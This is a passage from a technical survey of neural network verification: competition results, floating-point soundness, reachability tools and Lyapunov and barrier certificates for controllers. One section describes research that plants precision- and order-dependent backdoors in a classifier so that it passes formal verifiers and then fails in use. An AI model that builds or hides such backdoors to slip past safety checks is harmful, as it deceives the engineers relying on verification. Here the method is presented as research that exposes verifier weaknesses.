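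Splitting input ranges works well for controllers, which tend to have few inputs. Halving each of six ranges produces 64 boxes, whereas halving the range of all 3,072 inputs in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷². For networks with that many inputs, a verifier can instead split on neurons, with one case where a given neuron is on and another where it is off. In principle this makes the method complete for ReLU networks, since there are finitely many on/off patterns, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

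### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared network verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first. It also came first the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks.

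In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without that benchmark, it settled 91%.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
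| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the 138-million-parameter network but only 62% of those on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The size of the input region also matters. In the object recognition benchmark, typical problems let the camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, so solving them doesn't show that a robot recognises the object from anywhere in the room. The quadrotor benchmark has the smallest network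 in the table, but its problems cover whole rings of states around the resting point. Only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved anything on that benchmark.

Benchmark designers also select their problems. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark removed problems that a simple bounding pass could solve, so 62% does not estimate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. Kaulen ran a less selective test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each. α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% of the problems for the worst network.

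Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. Some of the original questions about the aircraft networks took days. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The published totals combine these two faults, although a false proof can put an unsafe controller into service, while a bad counterexample wastes an engineer's time. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 faulty results, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The α,β-CROWN error came on a benchmark built to test soundness, with planted counterexamples that the usual searches miss.

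For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But ACT had ten wrong or unsupported results elsewhere, and the people who designed the vision-transformer problems had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. ACT's additional proofs may be correct, but the competition offers little evidence either way.

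### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers try to prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. In a real network, the order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once.

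Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this in *No Soundness in the Real World* to build networks that pass verification and then fail in use. They took a handwritten-digit classifier and added neurons that compute sums like the one above and scramble the output depending on the result. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a GPU, labelled 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

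They then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, three of which used β-CROWN, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the backdoors triggered by the order of addition, although the second of these never activated in the eight environments they tried. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round.

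Someone has to plant these failures, so the results matter most when a network comes from a supplier who might have tampered with it. In an honest network, the rounding errors are usually small. When n terms are added in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, a standard bound limits the error to at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the total of their absolute values. For 64 terms whose absolute values total 10, the bound is about 0.00004. For the planted sum, the bound is about 6, far more than the correct result of 1. A verifier could add an allowance like this at every layer, but this would make its bounds looser.

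Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer running a network to be sound for the deployed network. If the precision, rounding and order of operations are all fixed, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have known limits. Both options look more practical for a small controller on a single processor than for a large network on a GPU. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, already accounts for its own floating-point rounding soundly when it runs on an ordinary processor. But its results may still not hold for a network that later runs with a different precision or order of operations.

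Rounding also makes it hard to decide what counts as a counterexample. The 2026 organizers recomputed each reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. If it broke the condition only when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still received its points, but another tool that had proved the condition lost no points. One cruise-control benchmark has 50 problems. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools received credit for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 + 17 is more than 50, at least one problem was counted as both proved and violated, probably because of the tolerance rule.

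### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "verified" usually comes with no such easy check, so the user has to trust the verifier's code. It is becoming harder to establish that trust by reading the code. For example, Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It had no wrong verdicts in 2026.

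A proof-producing verifier supplies evidence for each positive verdict. For linear inequalities, this evidence can be a list of multipliers. On the half of the cart's range where x lies in [0, 1], the next position is 0.5x, so a violation would need both x ≤ 1 and 0.5x > 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the second, so the multiplier 0.5 is all the evidence needed to show that this half contains no violation. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

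The complete proof is a tree, with a branch for each split and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A short program can check it using exact fractions. Omri Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs can be very long because they grow with the number of splits. Checking them catches bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but the proofs describe the network as computed with exact real numbers. A valid proof could therefore exist for the digit classifier that fails in 32-bit arithmetic.

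### From the network to the machine

As the small example showed, a proof that |u| ≤ 0.5 whenever |x| ≤ 1 stays valid even if the motor is wired backwards and the cart becomes unsafe. Robustness to small input changes, which most of the image benchmarks test, gives even less assurance of safety. A network that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly robust, but it pushes a cart from the middle to 1.5 in three steps.

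The condition to check must therefore come from an argument about the plant. VerSAILLE takes it from a proved control envelope. The alternative is to include the plant in F, as the calculation of x + u did for the cart. The competition's quadrotor benchmark does this, but its plant is a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor's equations of motion. Extending the 68 stability proofs to the equations themselves would also require a bound on the plant network's error.

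For the cart, checking one step is enough for all time, because [−1, 1] is an invariant. Without an invariant, the verifier has to check each step in turn, using the computed range of positions from one step as the starting region for the next, so any looseness in the bounds carries over. With α = 0.5 and no splitting, the computed range shrinks by a quarter at each step, while the true range halves. After five steps, the computed range is about [−0.24, 0.24], although the cart is within 0.04 of the middle. The looseness is harmless here, but in a machine whose motion drives nearby states apart, the computed range can grow until it reaches the unsafe region.

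## Computing every state the machine can reach

Reachability analysis computes the range of states a machine can reach in one step, then uses that range as the start of the next step. The result is a set that contains every state the machine can be in, from any allowed start, up to a time limit. If that set never touches the unsafe region, the machine is safe for that long. Unlike VerSAILLE, the method does not require a user to supply a control envelope or an invariant. Its main weakness is that the computed set can include so many states the machine cannot actually reach that it is useless for proving safety.

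### One control period at a time

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the algorithm behind CORA's results in the yearly competition. It repeats the same steps in every control period:

1. Take a set R that contains every state the machine can be in when the period begins. In the first period, R is the starting set X₀.
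2. Bound the network's output over R. This gives a set of possible actions.
3. Combine the states and actions into one set of pairs (x, u), recording as far as possible which actions go with which states.
4. Push this set through the plant's equations for one period, allowing for every disturbance within the bounds. Compute one set for the end of the period and another for all the moments in between.
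5. Drop u from the end set, which becomes R for the next period.

In step 4, u counts as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. This represents the zero-order hold and allows the use of any reachability method for ordinary differential equations.

To prove safety, the tool checks that none of the sets for the moments in between overlaps the unsafe region. To prove that the machine reaches a goal, it checks that the final set lies entirely inside the goal region. An over-approximation is enough for both proofs because it contains every state the machine can actually reach.

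The method is sound by induction, as *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows for discrete-time models. R contains every possible state at the start. If R contains every possible state at the beginning of a period, and no calculation leaves any out, the new R contains every possible state at the end of that period. Leaving out a single state in one period would break the argument for all later periods.

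### Why no algorithm is always exact

A hybrid automaton is a hybrid system with a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation. Rules determine when the system may switch modes and how its variables change when it does. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. This is true even of simple automata whose variables change at constant rates.

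A hybrid automaton can act as a computer. A variable with the value 2⁻ⁿ can store the whole number n. Halving the variable adds one to n, doubling it subtracts one, and checking whether it equals 1 shows whether n is zero. Two such counters, with a mode for each line of a program, are enough to run any computer program. An algorithm that could always decide reachability could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

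Reachability tools get around this in two ways. First, they set a time limit. The controller acts once per period, so a 5-second run with a 0.1-second period has exactly 50 periods, and the computation ends. Second, they over-approximate, which means they compute a set that encloses the exact reachable set. Kochdumper and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact set for a general nonlinear plant, even over one period. The time-limited proof extends to all time if the computed sets yield an invariant, as in the method of Kresse and colleagues.

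The reachable set can be computed exactly for some machines, such as linear plants with neural network controllers (Zhang and Xu, 2022, *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*). But a ReLU network with v neurons can split one set into as many as 2ᵛ pieces, and each further control period can split those pieces again. Kochdumper and colleagues describe early tools that computed the network's output exactly, then had to merge the pieces to keep their number manageable. The merged shape often contained many states that the machine could not reach, so much of the benefit of exactness was lost.

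### How error accumulates

The cart from the small example shows how much step 3 affects the result. Its position follows x⁺ = x + u, and the network's output is u = −0.5x. The table gives the computed range of positions for a starting range of ±1.

| Method | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and u as independent intervals | ±1.5 | ±7.6 | ±57.7 |
| Linear bounds on u (α = 0.5) | ±0.75 | ±0.24 | ±0.056 |
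| Linear bounds, starts split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.031 | ±0.001 |

The last row is exact. The interval for u in the first row is also exact, so the error in that row does not come from the network's bounds. If x lies within ±r, then u lies within ±0.5r, and adding the two intervals gives ±1.5r, so the range grows by half at every step.

Linear bounds keep the connection between x and u, so the computed range shrinks. Splitting the starting range at zero makes these bounds exact at every step, because each half stays on its own side of zero.

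Splitting the starting range without keeping the connection between x and u only delays the problem. If a tool divides the range into 100 equal pieces and treats x and u as independent within each piece, the midpoint of each piece now halves at every step, as it should, but the width still grows by 50%. After ten steps, all the pieces lie within about ±0.58, which is safe, but after twelve they extend to ±1.3 and the proof fails.

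### Boxes, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

The same problem arises between state variables. Suppose a plant with two variables rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A tool that stores the reachable set as an upright square has to enclose the rotated square in a new upright one, which is √2 times as wide. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the square is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

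Representing the set as a zonotope avoids the error that rotation would otherwise add. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. The square with corners at (±1, ±1), for instance, consists of all points a(1, 0) + b(0, 1), where a and b lie between −1 and 1. To rotate the square, a tool rotates only the two vectors, which adds no error however often the plant repeats the motion.

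Shared factors also keep the connection between the state and the action. For the cart, the linear bounds amount to

(x, u) = (1, −0.5)a + (0, 0.25)b.

The factor a is the cart's position, and b covers the uncertainty that the linear bounds leave in u. Adding the two coordinates gives x + u = 0.5a + 0.25b, which lies within ±0.75. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) build their method on this idea in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, using symbolic expressions that carry linear dependencies between the network and the plant.

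But zonotopes are always convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points, while the reachable sets of nonlinear machines often bend. For example, suppose the machine can reach exactly the points on the parabola (a, a²) from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). Any convex set that contains this parabola also contains (0, 1), halfway between the two ends. If there is an obstacle at (0, 1), a tool that uses zonotopes has to return "unknown", even though the machine never reaches that point.

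A polynomial zonotope can represent this parabola exactly, because its factors can be multiplied together and raised to powers. Kochdumper and colleagues use such sets for the network as well as the plant. They replace each neuron's ReLU with a quadratic function and add an interval for the error. For an input z between −1 and 1, one of their formulas gives

ReLU(z) = (z + 1)²/4 + e, where −0.25 ≤ e ≤ 0.

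The narrowest strip between parallel straight lines has an error range of 0.5, which is twice as wide. In the cart's network, the squared terms from the two neurons cancel, leaving u = −0.5x with an error of at most 0.125. The next position is then within ±0.625 without splitting, compared with ±0.75 for the linear bounds.

The extra precision makes the set more complex, since squaring a polynomial adds terms and a deep network requires squaring many times. The tool therefore has to simplify the set occasionally, which makes it looser, or use straight lines for some of the layers. Even so, Kochdumper and colleagues report that their method was faster than every earlier tool on all but two of their closed-loop benchmarks, often by a wide margin. A cruise-control benchmark took 2 seconds, compared with 312 for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0, two tools that use Taylor models. However, they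 took the other tools' times from published papers, so differences between computers account for some of the gap.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For the plant, the polynomial's variables are the starting state and the time, so it records how each later state depends on the starting state, as the factors of a polynomial zonotope do.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability* and many other methods construct Taylor models with Picard iteration, which can be tried on the equation ẋ = −x. Suppose x₀, the starting state, lies between 0 and 1, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The solution must satisfy

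x(τ) = x₀ − ∫₀^τ x(s) ds.

Putting the constant guess x = x₀ into the right-hand side gives a better one, x₀(1 − τ). To bound its error, suppose that the true solution is x₀(1 − τ) + r(τ), where r stays within ±0.01. Putting this into the right-hand side gives

x₀(1 − τ) + x₀τ²/2 − ∫₀^τ r(s) ds.

The sum of the last two terms stays between −0.001 and 0.006 throughout the step. This range fits inside the assumed ±0.01, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution stays within the bounds. The actual error for x₀ = 1 at the end of the step is about 0.0048. If the new range had not fitted, the tool would have tried a wider interval or a shorter step.

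The error interval is a box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. Kochdumper and colleagues identify the interval's rapid growth as the bottleneck in POLAR and Verisig 2.0. A polynomial zonotope represents its error as a zonotope, which can rotate with the plant's dynamics.

The analysis can also lose precision when it passes results from the plant calculation to the network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* explains that related tools typically turn the Taylor model into plain intervals before they bound the network, which discards the dependencies between variables. The paper's tool, DiffReach, passes a linear Taylor model directly to the network verifier. In one test, DiffReach bounded the states of a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds on a GPU. The computed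 position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those in 100,000 simulated runs. The simulations can miss extreme states, so the true overestimate may be smaller.

Long runs remain hard to analyze. When the team made the test runs for a single quadrotor with a neural controller up to five times longer, 42% of them ended with infinitely large sets. Splitting the ranges of three angles reduced this to 24%. Splitting helped less on a robot arm with ten joints. The horizontal position of the arm's tip varied by 0.48 units across the simulated runs, while DiffReach computed a range of 0.84 without splitting and 0.74 with 512 pieces.

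The polynomial itself can also be a poor choice. A Taylor polynomial matches a function closely around one point, but a reachability tool needs it to be accurate over a whole range. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks use in place of ReLU and whose values lie between 0 and 1. For inputs from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by as much as 3.46, and at degree 64 the error reaches 1.6 million. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero, so adding terms increases the error beyond that distance.

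Chebyshev polynomials instead fit the whole range, and at degree 10 their largest error here is 0.00044. Xie and Alanwar report that this change alone turned some closed-loop verdicts from "unknown" to "proven". The change makes no difference for plants whose equations are polynomials, and little for those with only sines, cosines or exponentials. Their proofs are for discrete-time models, so extending them to continuous motion would require further error bounds.

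### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

The 2026 competition compared four tools on 12 benchmarks, running every tool on the same server with a 64-core processor. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the bounds of the reachable set as the state of a larger system, so one simulation of that system gives bounds that contain every run of the machine.

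The table shows selected verdicts, with times in seconds. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (no hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
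| Double pendulum, tighter limits | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 | – |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| CartPole | proved for fewer starts, 227 | unknown | – | – |

No tool was best on every problem. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its team shrank each of the six starting ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. On the double pendulum with looser limits, CORA failed, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

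The two double pendulum problems use different controllers. The competition labels the controller that fails "more robust", but it has to meet tighter limits, keeping all angles and angular speeds within ±1.5. Starting from 1.3 in all four variables, the pendulum exceeds these limits within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. Finding a violation usually takes much less computing than proving that none exists, because one run is enough. JuliaReach and CORA confirm such runs with rigorous enclosures, while CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation.

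Nobody has proved the docking property for the full starting set. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition, the only one of its kind in the competition. The narrow margin probably adds to the difficulty. In the least favourable start, the distance is 99.0 and the speed is 0.396, just below the limit of 0.403, so overestimating the initial speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when its team halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

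CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the error can build up over 500 periods. The property also requires the position, angle and angular velocity to end up within ±0.001, although the position and angle can start anywhere within ±0.1. CORA's proof covers only the smaller starting set described earlier. CROWN-Reach's results list its "unknown" under "Balancing", which seems to be the same problem.

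The running times do not include the work teams did to adjust their tools for each benchmark. A result reported as "proved" can also cover less than the benchmark requires. In the unicycle model, for example, a small disturbance acts on the acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

### Why immrax rejects the single pendulum

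The single pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright. The controller has to bring it to an angle between 0 and 1 within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. But immrax found a violation, and its team shows a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set that reaches the required range too late.

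Both verdicts can be correct, because immrax leaves out the benchmark's 0.05-second hold and assumes that the controller responds continuously. A delay of at most 0.05 seconds therefore determines whether this controller passes. One possible reason the faster response fails is that the push needed to move the pendulum weakens as it approaches upright, so holding an older, stronger push gets it there slightly sooner. Sasaki and colleagues do not analyse the cause.

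immrax's result on another benchmark, the attitude control of a rotating body, is unclear because the competition's table lists a violation but the accompanying text reports a proof.

### Little change since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same four tools and a fifth, NNV from Vanderbilt University, which did not return in 2026. CORA settled every problem that NNV settled. The other four tools' verdicts barely changed between the two years, and docking and CartPole stayed open.

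The main progress was in speed. After its developers rewrote the code for Taylor models, JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum with looser limits, and 7 seconds instead of 16 for the unicycle. It became slower on some other problems, such as attitude control, where its time rose from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds. CROWN-Reach still took almost an hour for the quadrotor.

The networks are also still small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers that check a network on its own can handle far larger ones, but a reachability tool has to bound the network's outputs again in every control period. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks and more complex plants for future competitions, although no tool has yet solved two of the current twelve benchmarks.

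## Lyapunov and barrier functions as proofs of stability and safety

A reachability tool calculates a system's possible future states one control period at a time, and every period can add error. A certificate avoids this calculation by using a function of the state, such as x², that satisfies an inequality at every state in some region. The inequality applies to a single step or instant, but it guarantees a property of the system's behavior for all time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to prove stability, and control theorists later developed barrier functions to prove safety.

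### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V behaves like the energy of a pendulum that friction slows until it hangs still. Let x* be the resting point and g(x) the state one step after x, with the controller's action included. V must be continuous and, throughout an invariant set S around x*, must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number greater than 0 and at most 1.

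After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it falls towards zero. Since V is zero only at x*, a state in a bounded region must approach x*. V also never rises, so a run that starts near x*, where V is small, stays near it.

In continuous time, V changes at the rate V̇ = ∇V·f, where the gradient ∇V is the vector of V's slopes along each state coordinate and f is the velocity of the state. The condition becomes V̇ ≤ −κV, which gives V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−κt). The rest of the argument stays the same.

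For the cart from the small example, V = x² is a Lyapunov function. Each step halves x, so V falls from x² to 0.25x². The decrease is 0.75x², so κ is 0.75. This proves that x = 0 is asymptotically stable without requiring a formula for the cart's position after k steps.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every allowed start. In discrete time, it must also satisfy

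h(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

By induction, h then stays at or above zero forever, so the set where h ≥ 0 is an invariant and the machine never reaches an unsafe state. A common stricter version, h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) with γ between 0 and 1, also limits each step to using up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin.

For continuous time, Li and colleagues require ḣ ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0, for some positive α. A run that starts with h(0) > 0 then satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt) > 0, so it can approach the boundary but can't reach it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition that is equivalent, after a change of sign, to ḣ > 0 wherever h = 0. A run can't become unsafe under this condition, because h would have to fall from zero to below zero and it is rising wherever it equals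 zero.

### The cart with a disturbance

Suppose wind pushes the cart by up to 0.4 at each step, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.4. If |x| ≤ c now, the next position is at most 0.5c + 0.4 from the middle. The interval |x| ≤ c is therefore an invariant if

0.5c + 0.4 ≤ c, which means c ≥ 0.8.

Setting c = 0.8 proves that a cart starting within 0.8 of the middle stays safe forever, and setting c = 1 extends the proof to every allowed start. The cart is no longer asymptotically stable, because a gust can push it away from the middle.

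Li and colleagues give a condition for larger systems. It bounds the energy that the disturbance can add in one step by some function ψ(w):

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w).

If ψ(w) never exceeds s, the set V ≤ ρ is invariant whenever ρ ≥ s/κ, because (1 − κ)ρ + s is then at most ρ. For the cart, the inequality (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q² gives V(next state) ≤ 0.5x² + 2w², so κ = 0.5 and s = 0.32. The smallest ρ that meets the condition is 0.64, which gives the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 again.

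With |w| ≤ 0.6, the same calculation gives c ≥ 1.2, so no interval inside the safe range works. This agrees with the small example, where a push of 0.6 gave a counterexample.

### The region of attraction

Most machines are stable only from some initial states. A controller can balance a pole after a small push but not after a large one. The region of attraction of x* is the set of all initial states from which the system converges to x*.

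For the system x⁺ = x³, this region is |x| < 1, since runs that start there converge to zero and runs that start with |x| > 1 diverge. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the Lyapunov condition is x⁶ ≤ 0.9x², which holds up to |x| = 0.974. The certificate therefore covers all but a thin strip at each end of the region, and a poorer choice of V could miss much more.

A network verifier checks conditions over boxes, but a run can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by 10%, and let V be the squared distance. V falls everywhere, but a run that starts at (1, 1), a corner of the box where both coordinates lie within ±1, moves to a point on one of the axes, 1.27 from the origin. That point is outside the box, where the verifier has not checked V.

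Li and colleagues therefore pick a level ρ and check that every x in the box B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

States in the box with V < ρ then form an invariant set, because the next state is also in the box and V is still below ρ. In the rotating example, ρ = 1 works because the disc of radius 1 fits inside the box. For continuous motion, the state must also never move outward through a side of the box where V is within the chosen level. α,β-CROWN can check all these inequalities with branch and bound.

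### Trouble at the resting point

Even a correct Lyapunov function V is hard to verify close to x*. V does not decrease at x* and decreases very little nearby, so a slightly loose bound can fail to prove the decrease.

The cart example shows why splitting the region doesn't help. On the piece |x| ≤ r, bounding the two terms of V(g(x)) − V(x) separately puts the first between 0 and 0.25r² and the second between 0 and r². The upper bound on the difference is then 0.25r², which is positive however small r is. Tighter bounds would solve this case, but in larger systems the bounds nearly always remain somewhat loose.

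A small tolerance lets the verifier finish but weakens the verified claim. Li and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ in their example code, and with that value the cart's piece passes once r is below 0.002. With κ = 0.1, the claim becomes V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V falls towards 10⁻⁵ and may stop there. For V = x², the cart settles within about 0.003 of the middle.

In continuous time, Li and colleagues instead exclude a small set around x* where V ≤ c₁. They prove that every run starting in the larger set V ≤ c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there. For a drone that has to hover within a centimetre of a point, this is as useful as convergence if the small set keeps the drone within that distance.

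### Control barrier functions

The conditions so far assume a fixed controller. A control barrier function requires only that, in each state where h ≥ 0, at least one allowed action makes ḣ ≥ −αh. In many machines ḣ depends linearly on the action, so its largest value occurs at a corner of the allowed range and a verifier has to check only the corners.

The braking car has such a function, namely its spare distance h = d − v²/(2B). If the car's acceleration is a, then

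ḣ = −v − (a/B)·v.

Full braking keeps h constant, as before, so it satisfies the condition. The condition also allows acceleration at A if v(1 + A/B) ≤ αh. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and α = 10 per second, this requires 2.67 m of spare distance, so the obstacle must be at least 36.00 m away.

The envelope proved in differential dynamic logic required 36.01 m for a controller that decides every 0.1 seconds. The difference arises because the barrier condition assumes the controller can change its action at any instant. If the car is 36.00 m away and accelerates for 0.1 seconds, it ends up 1.3 cm short of the distance it needs to stop. With α = 100, it could end up 2.4 m short. A continuous-time certificate is therefore not a proof for a controller that samples and holds, unless the change during the hold is also bounded.

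A control barrier function also does not show that a particular neural network outputs safe actions. The designer has to check that the network's actions satisfy the barrier condition, or add a safety filter that corrects them.

### Searching for polynomials

For simple plants, engineers can often guess a certificate from physical quantities such as energy or stopping distance. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when the plant's dynamics and the certificate are both polynomial. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative.

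Consider the system ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = −x − y³, and try V = ax² + by² with unknown a and b. The chain rule gives

−V̇ = 2ax⁴ + 2by⁴ − 2(a − b)xy.

Near the origin, the xy term outweighs the others and is negative in some directions, so its coefficient must be zero, which requires a = b. With a = b = 1, −V̇ is 2(x²)² + 2(y²)², which is positive everywhere except at the origin, so V proves stability. For larger problems, a solver finds the coefficients by semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of optimization over matrices.

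The method has several limits. It can miss valid certificates, because some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the user also has to choose which terms the polynomial may contain. The degree needed may be too high to be practical, because a polynomial of degree six has 28 coefficients in two variables but 18,564 in twelve, the number in the reachability competition's quadrotor. Solvers also round their numbers, so a careful proof needs a separate check of the result. Finally, most neural network controllers are not polynomials.

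### Training a network as the certificate

V or h can itself be a neural network, which can take far more shapes than a polynomial of low degree. Counterexample-guided synthesis trains such networks in a loop:

1. Train a candidate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition.
2. Have a verifier look for any state in the region where the candidate breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and train again.
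4. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop.

The same loop can train the controller along with the certificate. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train both this way, starting from 30,000 samples. For each counterexample, they add 20 slightly shifted copies so that the network also learns about the area around that point.

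A candidate is not proven until step 4, because it can still violate the conditions between samples. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, the tool FOSSIL needed an average of 17.4 rounds of training and verification on one system with eight state variables, so nearly all of its candidates failed. The loop may also never finish, because correcting the network in one place can make it violate the conditions in another.

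Li and colleagues add that counterexample training usually needs a specially chosen starting network, and that the final network can be hard to verify. They favour certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds during training. The verifier computes the worst possible violation for each piece of the region, and training reduces it. Gradient methods can do this because α,β-CROWN's bounds vary smoothly enough with the network's weights. In one comparison, on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

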